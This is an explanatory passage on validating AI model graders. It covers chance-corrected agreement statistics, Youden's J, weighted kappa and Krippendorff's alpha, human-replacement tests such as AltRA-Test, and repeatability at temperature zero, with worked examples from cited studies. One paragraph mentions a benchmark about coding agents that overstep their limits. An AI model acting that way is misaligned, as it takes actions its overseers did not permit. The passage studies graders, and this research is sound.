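*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case for graders of AI agents. Each grader looked for one kind of fault, and one of them judged whether the agent had broken its goal into a good plan. People had found 281 errors in the test material, of which 14 concerned the plan. The plan grader classified 92.5% of the 281 correctly, but a grader that never flagged a plan error would have scored 95%. The published precision and recall imply that the plan grader caught 10 of the 14 plan errors and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 267. These counts give a kappa of about 0.45 and a J of about 0.65, so the grader was useful despite its lower accuracy.

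### What ten flawed steps can show

Grader B's specificity of 80% comes from ten steps. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for shares, gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 94%, so B might catch nearly all flaws or only half of them. The simplest textbook formula is a poor choice for samples this small, because here it gives an interval of 55% to 105%.

The 90 sound steps give a much narrower interval for sensitivity, from 81% to 94%. Combining the two intervals puts J between about 0.37 and 0.84. Almost all of that width comes from the ten flawed steps, so labelling another 90 sound steps would barely narrow the range.

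If the true specificity is near 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 flawed steps. If one step in ten is flawed, a random sample would need about 600 steps to include that many, so it is often worth adding extra flawed items and then reweighting. If the ten flawed steps come from only three or four chains, the uncertainty is even larger.

### Why kappa falls when flaws are rare

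Kappa depends on the sample as well as the grader. In the next table, B's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the share of flawed steps changes.

| Share of steps that are flawed | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

As flaws become rarer, the agreement rate rises slightly and kappa falls steeply, even though the grader is just as good at telling sound steps from flawed ones. Kappas from samples with different shares of flaws are therefore hard to compare. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

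The paradox doesn't explain negative kappas, because rarity can push kappa towards zero but not below it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark about coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a grader's kappa on four criteria as 0.85, 0.37, −0.01 and −0.02, and attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of violations. Kappa and J always have the same sign, so a negative kappa means that the grader flagged a smaller share of the violations than of the clean items. For example, if people mark 2 items out of 100 and the grader marks 2 different ones, agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02. Such a result gives no evidence that the grader can find violations, although with so few of them it doesn't prove that the grader can't.

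Some researchers respond by choosing another statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed towards one label. It reports the agreement rate, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For two labels, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term shrinks when one label dominates. Both avoid kappa's collapse, but they are poor tests of a grader because both are higher for Grader A, which passes everything, than for Grader B. PABAK is 0.80 for Grader A and 0.76 for Grader B, and AC1 is 0.89 and 0.84.

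*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both the agreement rate and the chance-corrected figures, to help readers tell inconsistent grading from an effect of skewed labels. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but reporting the four counts is better still, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

### Youden's J or kappa?

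Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J on the basis of what graders are for. Developers often use a grader to compare models by how frequently their outputs are flawed. If *x* is the true share of flawed outputs, the share that the grader flags is

*y* = specificity × *x* + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − *x*)

When the true share of flawed steps changes by Δ*x*, the share a grader flags changes by *J* × Δ*x*. Suppose 10% of one model's steps are flawed and 20% of another's. Grader B flags 18.0% of the first model's steps and 24.9% of the second's, a difference of 6.9 percentage points instead of 10. Grader A flags no steps from either model, so its results show no difference between them.

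The paper also compares two real graders, one strict and one lenient, on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The paper doesn't give the graders' kappas, but they can be calculated from its counts.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement rate | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
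| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The lenient grader scores higher on agreement rate and kappa, and the strict one scores higher on J. Collot and colleagues consider the strict grader the right choice. It catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. J gives a miss 11 times the weight of a false alarm, because clean responses are 11 times as common as violations in this sample.

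J also leaves out sampling noise. When a grader raises many false alarms, the share it flags varies more from sample to sample, which makes differences between models harder to detect. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the grader's labels accounts for this and gives 1.55 for the strict grader and 1.53 for the lenient one, so the two would be about equally good for comparing models with violation rates near 8%.

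A simulation in the paper supports balanced accuracy more generally. It repeatedly drew three imaginary graders and five models, and checked which statistic picked the grader that ranked the models most accurately. Balanced accuracy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1. The simulation did not include kappa, so the paper offers only arguments against kappa.

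For many decompositions the truth isn't known, so that argument's claim that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known doesn't apply to them. Whether 50 km a day needs a justification, for example, is a matter of judgment, and the reference labels record what some annotators thought. Kappa treats both raters alike, so researchers can calculate it between two annotators and between an annotator and the grader, and compare the results, whereas J requires them to treat one rater's labels as correct. Kappa also extends easily to more than two labels and to ordered scales.

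Kappa also makes it easier to see when an agreement rate is unimpressive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity* and recommend making a chance-corrected figure the headline result. On JudgeBench, where a grader must pick the objectively correct answer from a pair, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the reference labels on 66% of items. Guessing would give about 50%, and the model's kappa was only 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 96% of items and had a kappa of 0.88.

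The paper's most striking result is that every grader's agreement rate on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Much of this gap probably arises because the agreement rate left out items that people had judged to be ties, and the two statistics are comparable only when calculated on the same items. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that would give the best grader, with 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.77, and the reported value is 0.51.

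Researchers even disagree about whether kappa is suitable when one label is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which evaluates chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to class imbalance. Collot and colleagues reject kappa because it is sensitive to imbalance. Both are partly right, because kappa is zero for a grader that always chooses the common label, but a useful grader's kappa still falls as the other label becomes rarer.

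J also has a weakness, because it can change when the grader's sensitivity or specificity changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for graders of exam answers, partly because a low J makes it hard to correct scores given at scale. When Gemma 4 31B graded mathematics, its J was 0.64 for answers from one model and 0.67 for answers from another. In biology, it was 0.18 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.34) for the first model and 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) for the second. J may also differ between models when the grader checks decompositions, if one model makes obvious mistakes and another makes subtle ones. J is still the better measure for choosing a grader to compare models, provided that researchers check it separately for each model.

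### When the grader gives scores

On an ordered scale, some disagreements are worse than others. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 in place of a 4 as just as wrong as a 0 in place of a 4. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that get score *i* from people and *j* from the grader, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is |*i* − *j*| for linear weights and (*i* − *j*)² for quadratic ones. A four-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference under linear weights, and 16 times as much under quadratic weights. Both weightings assume that the steps on the scale are equal, which may not be true of a rubric.

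Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, copes with missing labels, and can use similar weights:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is usually close to kappa. Alpha is −0.05 for Grader A and 0.50 for Grader B. Because alpha pools all the raters, it doesn't show which of them disagrees with the rest. A grader added to a group of three consistent annotators could disagree with them fairly often without lowering alpha much.

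Pearson's correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x* is the human score for an item, *y* is the grader's, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the raters, so a grader can correlate perfectly with people and still score everything too high. Suppose people rate the coverage of 20 decompositions from 0 to 4 and give each of the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 five times. The grader scores every decomposition one point higher.

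| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.68 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 |

This grader would be fine if researchers only wanted to rank the decompositions, but if they accepted everything that scored at least 3, all five decompositions that deserved a 2 would pass. Even quadratic weighted kappa is quite high, although the grader never gives the right score. Reporting the average difference between the grader's scores and people's would reveal the problem.

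*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument against relying on correlation. In the study, 54 models and three expert annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80, a more realistic standard for a grader than perfect agreement.

The paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical grader that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 real graders came close to such a gap. The 36 with correlations of at least 0.80 had kappas between 0.71 and 0.81. Correlation was therefore a reasonable first screen on this task, but it didn't separate graders near the human baseline from those clearly below it. For instance, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73. The paper then uses the baseline to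 test whether a grader can pass for a human annotator.

Jia and colleagues found a clearer case of a shifted scale. Their efficiency grader's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, but on a three-level scale the two matched only 36% of the time. They suggest that the grader scored too low because it sometimes penalised faults that had little to do with efficiency. On the original scale of 0 to 3, 95% of its scores were within one point of the human score. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a grader that always gave a 1 would be within one point of three of the four possible scores.

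Weighted kappa and alpha also have problems when one score dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which splits the reasoning in court judgments into separate issues, found that weighted kappa became erratic when most ratings were identical. Where the ratings were well spread, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. The lower quadratic figure suggests that disagreements were few but some were large.

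### What does "substantial agreement" mean?

Papers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Customary label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

These labels are a poor guide to whether a grader is good enough. Grader B's agreement is "substantial" when half the steps are flawed, "moderate" when a tenth are, and "slight" when a fiftieth are, though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three cases. The grader that scores everything one point too high also reaches "substantial" with quadratic weights, even though none of its scores match the human ones.

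Researchers also apply the labels for kappa inconsistently. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), calls a kappa of 0.67 "moderate", although it would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. A better description would give the kappa with its interval, the kappa between annotators, and the number of flaws the grader missed.

### What an overall figure hides

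*BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on reasoning about series of brain scans. Each case has six steps, from locating an abnormality to a final synthesis. Two neuroradiologists scored model answers for ten cases on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing each other's scores or the grader's. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

| Step | Grader and reviewer 1 | Grader and reviewer 2 | Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 |
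|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locating the abnormality | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2. Early change | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 3. Nature of the change | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 4. Course over time | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5. Latest status | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6. Final synthesis | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| All 60 answers | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Steps 3 and 6 have different problems, although the bottom row suggests only that the grader does somewhat worse than a human reviewer throughout. On step 3, the reviewers agreed almost perfectly with each other and the grader agreed with neither, so the grader probably needs work there. On step 6, the reviewers agreed so poorly that their scores can't show whether the grader was right. Fixing that step requires a clearer rubric or a discussion between the reviewers.

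These differences are only suggestive, because each step has ten answers. Even the overall figures are uncertain, since the 95% interval for agreement between the grader and reviewer 1 runs from 0.56 to 0.86, which covers three of the customary labels. Reviewer 1 also rescored the answers after the team had finalised the rubric, which may have brought the two reviewers' scores closer together.

The reviewers also marked critical errors, and for these the kind of disagreement matters more than the amount. The grader's kappa was 0.48 with one reviewer and 0.55 with the other. It passed every answer that either reviewer considered free of critical errors, but caught only 48% of the errors marked by reviewer 1 and 54% of those marked by reviewer 2. The published rates imply that the grader flagged 15 answers, while the reviewers flagged 31 and 28. The grader's flags were therefore very reliable,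 but its passes were not, since reviewer 1 found a critical error in 16 of the 45 answers it passed.

Averages over criteria also hide large differences between criteria. Jia and colleagues' graders matched human scores 73% of the time on average in the test set, but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 36% to 88%.

| Criterion | Agreement rate on three levels | Correlation on the original scale |
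|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 88% | 0.76 |
| Choice of tools | 87% | 0.90 |
| Following the plan | 86% | 0.92 |
| Use of tools | 73% | 0.71 |
| Quality of the plan | 70% | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 36% | 0.62 |

The average makes the efficiency grader look far better than it was and the logical consistency grader look worse. Agreement varied similarly in the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis. Its three graders had overall kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Researchers should therefore validate a grader on each criterion they plan to use, with enough flawed items for each.

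Reviews that combine many studies lose even more detail. Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies that used model graders. In the 13 for which they compare rates of agreement with experts, the rate ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. The medians come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between them doesn't show how much agreement was due to chance. In one study that reported both measures, the agreement rate was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.51.

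The choice of reference labels can matter more than the choice of statistic. In another study in the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is easy to achieve, because when two experts disagree about a yes-or-no label, either verdict matches one of them.

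## When may a model replace human annotators?

A model may replace a human annotator if a test shows that it labels as well as a typical annotator, within a margin the researchers set in advance. Two recent tests compare the model's labels with those of at least three people. Because both measure how closely the model resembles the annotators, they suit criteria that human judgment defines, such as clarity, better than step validity, which has a right answer whatever the annotators think.

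### Agreeing as well as people do

Researchers often justify a grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, make this argument unusually carefully for three graders of model-written scientific formulas. One grader checks a formula against a list of validity requirements, such as never giving a negative value. Another rates how much of a hidden equation the formula recovers, and a third checks whether a formula written from memory matches the published one.

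Five experts labelled 135 items for each grader without seeing the grader's label or the name of the model that wrote the formula. The researchers chose the items evenly across nine models and across the grader's scores, so that rare scores were well represented.

| Grader | Kappa with the experts' combined label | Kappa between pairs of experts (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
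| Recovered structure | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |
| Match from memory | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |

All three graders have kappas within the range found between pairs of experts, and the study concludes that they can score the benchmark at scale. This is good evidence but not a test, because weaker evidence widens the range. The lower end is the kappa of the two experts who agreed least, so adding a careless annotator makes it easier for a grader to qualify. Using fewer items has the same effect, since kappas from small samples vary more. The validity grader only just qualifies, with a kappa equal to the lowest between any two experts.

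The two columns also measure different things, because one compares the grader with the combined label of five experts and the other compares each expert with one colleague. Suppose two labels are equally common and five annotators each label 85% of items correctly, with independent mistakes. Any two of them will have a kappa of about 0.49. Their majority label is right 97% of the time, so a sixth annotator of the same quality will have a kappa of about 0.66 with it. A grader that is right on only 76% of items would have a kappa of about 0.49 with the majority label, and so would appear to be as good as annotators who are right on 85%.

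Huang and colleagues also compared the graders with each expert separately, which is fairer, and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88. Those figures are close to the kappas between the experts, but the paper gives one range for all three graders, so it doesn't settle the question for the validity grader.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the grader is worse than a person by at least a stated margin. The grader passes only if the labels make that assumption implausible, so a small or noisy sample makes passing harder.

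### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose such a test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators who have labelled many of the same items. With only two, it could show which of them the grader resembles more, but not whether the grader fits the group.

The researchers set one annotator aside and compare both that person and the grader with the rest. For a label such as "sound" or "flawed", the score on each item is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. The grader has the advantage on an item if its score is at least as high as the person's, and the person has the advantage if the reverse is true, so a tie counts for both. The grader wins against this annotator if a one-sided *t*-test supports

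*ρ*(grader) > *ρ*(annotator) − *ε*

Here *ρ* is the share of items on which each annotator, model or human, has the advantage. The margin *ε* allows for a small loss of quality because model labels are much cheaper.

The researchers repeat the test for every annotator. Running several tests makes a win by chance more likely, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter thresholds. The grader passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it wins against, is at least one half.

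Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost more and tend to be more reliable. This gives graders the most leeway where human labels are best, which is hard to defend when mistakes have serious consequences. In their experiments, the result depended heavily on the margin, with almost every model failing at margins below 0.05 and almost all passing at margins above 0.3.

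### An example with 50 decompositions

Suppose three experts (Ana, Ben and Cleo) and a grader each label 50 decompositions as sound or flawed. On every item, either all four agree or one disagrees with the other three.

| Who disagreed with the other three | Items |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 |
| The grader | 6 |
| Ana | 6 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 |

With Ana set aside, the grader does better than she does on the six items where she alone disagreed with the others, and worse on the six where it alone disagreed. They tie on the other 38 items. For example, where Ben alone disagreed, Ana and the grader both matched Cleo and not Ben. A tie counts for both, so each has the advantage on 44 of the 50 items, or 88%.

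The test statistic is *t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*), where *d* is the annotator's *ρ* minus the grader's. If each item scores +1 when the annotator did better, −1 when the grader did and 0 for a tie, *d* is also the mean of these scores and *s* is their standard deviation. For Ana, *d* is 0 and *s* is 0.495, so with a margin *ε* of 0.2, *t* is −0.2 / 0.070, or −2.86.

| Set aside | *ρ*(annotator) | *ρ*(grader) | *d* | *t* | *p*-value | Threshold |
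|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | −2.86 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Ben | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | −2.51 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Cleo | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −1.94 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the grader if the grader were truly worse by the full margin. The grader wins against Ana and Ben. It would also have beaten Cleo at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it does not after the correction. Its winning rate is two thirds, so it passes. With a margin of 0.15, it would not have beaten any of them.

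The large number of ties creates a problem when flaws are rare. Grader A in the previous section passed all 100 steps, although 10 were flawed. If three experts had each labelled all 100 correctly, each would do better than the grader on the 10 flawed steps and tie with it on the other 90, so *d* would be only 0.10. With a margin of 0.2, the grader would win against all three experts without finding any of the flaws.

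Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose weighting each item by the inverse of the frequency of its majority label. The 10 flawed steps then carry as much total weight as the 90 sound ones, *d* rises to 0.5, and Grader A fails. Anyone who uses the test on decompositions should use this version unless sound and flawed items are about equally common.

### AltRA-Test

Often no group of annotators labels the same set of items, because each person has time for only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three creators of the earlier test, designed *ALTRA-TEST* for this situation. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from any annotators.

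The test samples the labelled items at random with replacement. For each sampled item, it picks three human labels as an all-human panel, then forms a mixed panel by replacing one of them with the grader's label. It calculates agreement, usually Krippendorff's alpha, for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels. The test repeats this a few hundred times, and the grader passes if the mixed panels' agreement stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

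With panels of three, the recommended margin is 0.1 × (1 − alpha), where alpha is the agreement among people. The test is therefore much stricter when people agree closely. The allowed drop in agreement from replacing one label in three is 0.009 if alpha is 0.91 and 0.07 if alpha is 0.3.

The margin of 0.1 is easier to interpret as a rate of disagreement. Replacing one label in a panel of three changes two of the three pairs of labels, so if the grader uses each label about as often as people do, the margin lets it disagree with people at most 15% more often than they disagree with one another (0.1 divided by two thirds).

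In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, two experts disagree 14.7% of the time on average, and the grader disagrees with an expert 19.3% of the time. That is 32% more often, so the grader would fail AltRA-Test even though it passed the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.2. More items with the same pattern wouldn't help it pass.

The tests can also differ on real data. Omar and colleagues compared them in 94 cases, using a margin of 0.1 for the older test, and the verdicts matched in 68. On a dataset about irony, nine of the 11 graders passed AltRA-Test and none passed the other test. Researchers who run both tests and report the more favourable result can therefore make a grader look better than it is, so they should choose the test and its margin before seeing any results.

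### How often do graders pass?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as graders on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks for reasoning before the label, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of grader and dataset. They passed in 95 when the researchers counted each grader's best prompt. The 95 is probably somewhat too high, because a grader with several attempts on the same items has more chances to pass by luck.

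About 100 items are often enough. Graders that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. In simulations with four possible labels, 88% of graders that were more accurate than the simulated people passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Labels with only two values, such as "sound" and "flawed", require more items, as only 82% of the better graders passed with 200.

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items for the Alternative Annotator Test. That was usually enough with a margin of 0.2, but a margin of 0.1 typically needed 100 to 150.

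AltRA-Test is unsuitable when human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a grader that labelled items at random never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Five of the 20 real datasets had human agreement below 0.2, and most of these recorded which of two images, videos or voices people preferred. A pass on those datasets is weak evidence of a grader's quality.

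None of the 20 datasets, or the ten that Calderon and colleagues used, concerns reasoning steps. The nearest is ChaosNLI, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. There, replacing one human label with the grader's left agreement the same or higher for eight of 11 graders with the default prompt. But human agreement was only 0.28, so the task was far less clear-cut than checking whether 7 × 50 is 350. These results show that the tests are practical, but not how often graders of reasoning would pass them.

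Pass rates vary between criteria, just as agreement does. The models Calderon and colleagues used are now obsolete, but the differences between criteria are still informative. When rating summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. With photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

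### Resembling people or being right

The main objection to both tests is that they reward a grader for resembling the annotators, even when the annotators are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible grader under their test for labels always gives the annotators' majority vote. Suppose three experts overlook the same flaws in 10 of 50 decompositions and make no other mistakes. A perfect grader would trail each of them by 0.2, so with a margin of 0.2 it could not be expected to pass, no matter how many similar items the researchers added.

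Omar and colleagues reply that many tasks have no ground truth to check labels against. When people rate the quality of a response, for example, human judgment defines the correct label, so a grader that resembles the annotators' shared judgment is right. The researchers contrast such tasks with checking whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct. They acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect mistakes that the grader shares with the annotators.

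There is some evidence that graders that resemble human annotators are also accurate. One of the image datasets has independent correct labels, and a typical annotator matched 94% of them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This result is encouraging but limited, because the annotators were nearly always right and a grader could hardly be accurate without resembling them.

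In a harder, simulated case, the people all leaned towards the same wrong answer and the graders did not. AltRA-Test still passed 91% of the graders that were better than people and 2% of those that were worse, while the Alternative Annotator Test passed 90% and 18% respectively. AltRA-Test therefore handled this bias fairly well, but the simulated people still gave the right label more often than the favoured wrong one. Its results could be much worse if most annotators miss a subtle error in a proof.

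For step validity, the objection is right. Whether a step follows from earlier ones doesn't depend on how many people noticed the mistake. The example with 50 decompositions shows how much this can matter. Suppose the majority was right on the 44 items where the grader did not stand alone, so that everything depends on the other six. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that compares the grader and each annotator with known correct labels and sets the margin to zero. Its verdict depends on who was right about those six items:

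| The grader's six lone verdicts | Grader's errors | Ana's errors | Ben's errors | Cleo's errors | Annotators the grader beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | None |
| All right | 0 | 12 | 10 | 7 | All three |

The labels are identical in both cases, so the original test can't distinguish them, but a careful expert review of six items would. Researchers should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the human annotators and the grader agreed, because both may have missed the same flaw.

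If only one specialist can check the steps, another version of the test treats that person's labels as correct and measures whether the grader or a less expert annotator comes closer to them. This is a sensible way to decide who should label the rest of a set of difficult proofs, but it counts the specialist's mistakes as correct.

The reply is more convincing for clarity and usefulness. A decomposition is clear if its intended readers can follow it, so a grader that disagrees with all of them is wrong about clarity. That leaves open which readers count. Beginners may need a step that experts find tedious, and a test that pools both groups could pass a grader that matches only the larger one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four graders passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one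 passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

Coverage falls between these cases. Annotators can check whether the text includes the walker's hours per day, but they have to judge whether readers need them. If the rubric specifies which gaps are acceptable, researchers can check most labels against it. If annotators must decide this themselves, a replacement test is a reasonable choice.

### After a pass or a fail

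A pass means the grader can stand in for one annotator from the group that took part. If those annotators did poor work, this is a low standard, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators and report how well they agreed. A pass doesn't show that the grader can replace a panel. A majority vote removes many random mistakes, so a grader that only matches one annotator would be less reliable than a majority vote of three.

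A failed test doesn't prove that the grader is worse than a person. In four cases, Omar and colleagues found that a grader maintained or raised agreement but still failed because the estimate was too uncertain. More labelled items may change that result. If the grader is clearly below the margin, more items will mostly confirm the problem. The researchers then need to improve the rubric or the grader and test it on fresh items, keep using people for that criterion, or use a small set of human labels to correct the grader's scores.

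Researchers can also base their main results on measures that don't need the grader. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that explain what the parts of small neural networks do. Two models graded the explanations, and they kept the lower score. Two people then graded a sample of 68 explanations of individual parts, along with the agents' descriptions of what each network does as a whole.

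| What they graded | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between graders and people |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a part | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that these figures confirm the validity of the graded scores. The figures support using the graders to compare agents, but they don't show that the graders could replace a person, since both kappas are lower than those between people. The gap is larger for the description of the whole task, even though Khan and colleagues call the graders' agreement there "almost perfect". With only two annotators, AltRA-Test can't determine whether the graders could replace a person, and the Alternative Annotator Test would be unreliable.

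The paper's headline table includes only one measure of the agents' working process, the share of code runs that finished without an error, which ranged from 52% to 93%. The paper discusses how sound the agents' plans for testing their hypotheses were, but leaves that judgment out of the table. A researcher whose grader fails on step validity could similarly report the share of arithmetic steps that a script confirms and leave the grader's verdicts out of the headline results.

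## Does the grader give the same verdict twice?

Graders usually give the same verdict twice. In three studies from 2026, they gave the same label in every run on 88% to 99% of items. When a grader changes its verdict, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. But a grader can also be wrong the same way every time, so repeatability is worth measuring alongside agreement with people but can't replace it.

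### Four kinds of consistency

The missing-step version of the walking example never gives the hours walked per day. A grader can be inconsistent about it in four ways.

| Kind | What changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | The grader passes it in one run and flags it in the next |
| Prompt sensitivity | The wording of the instructions, but not their meaning | The grader flags it when asked if a step is missing, but passes it when asked if all steps are present |
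| Cross-model consistency | The grader model | One model passes it and another flags it |
| Coherence | The question about the item | The grader calls the reasoning complete and also lists the hours as missing |

Researchers need to measure repeatability first, because it affects the other comparisons. If a grader changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun with the same prompt, a 5% change after rewording the prompt is not evidence that the wording had an effect.

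### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally picks one at random. A different token early in the grader's reasoning can lead to a different verdict. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one, but the output can still vary between runs.

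The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of additions depends on the shape of the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the computation may be deterministic for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

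*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt at temperature zero. The model's output was the same when the prompt ran alone and in three of four batches, but in a batch of eight it diverged at token 58. One prompt shows only that batching can change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of processors as well as the batch size, and found that the effect can be large on long reasoning. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared, but only researchers who run the model themselves can use this remedy.

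*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested graders on a commercial cloud service with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero, running each comparison of two chatbot replies ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader and the replies. These models are no longer current, but the range shows that one grader's repeatability does not reliably predict another's.

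### How often graders repeat themselves

The highest agreement figure comes from the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents. Its grader checked the same submissions against 556 rubric items three times, each in a fresh session with the same model, tools, rubrics and evidence. It gave 553 items (99.46%) the same label in all three runs. The rubric probably helped, because every item had a single expected outcome and listed the evidence needed to check it, whereas few judgments about coverage are that clear-cut.

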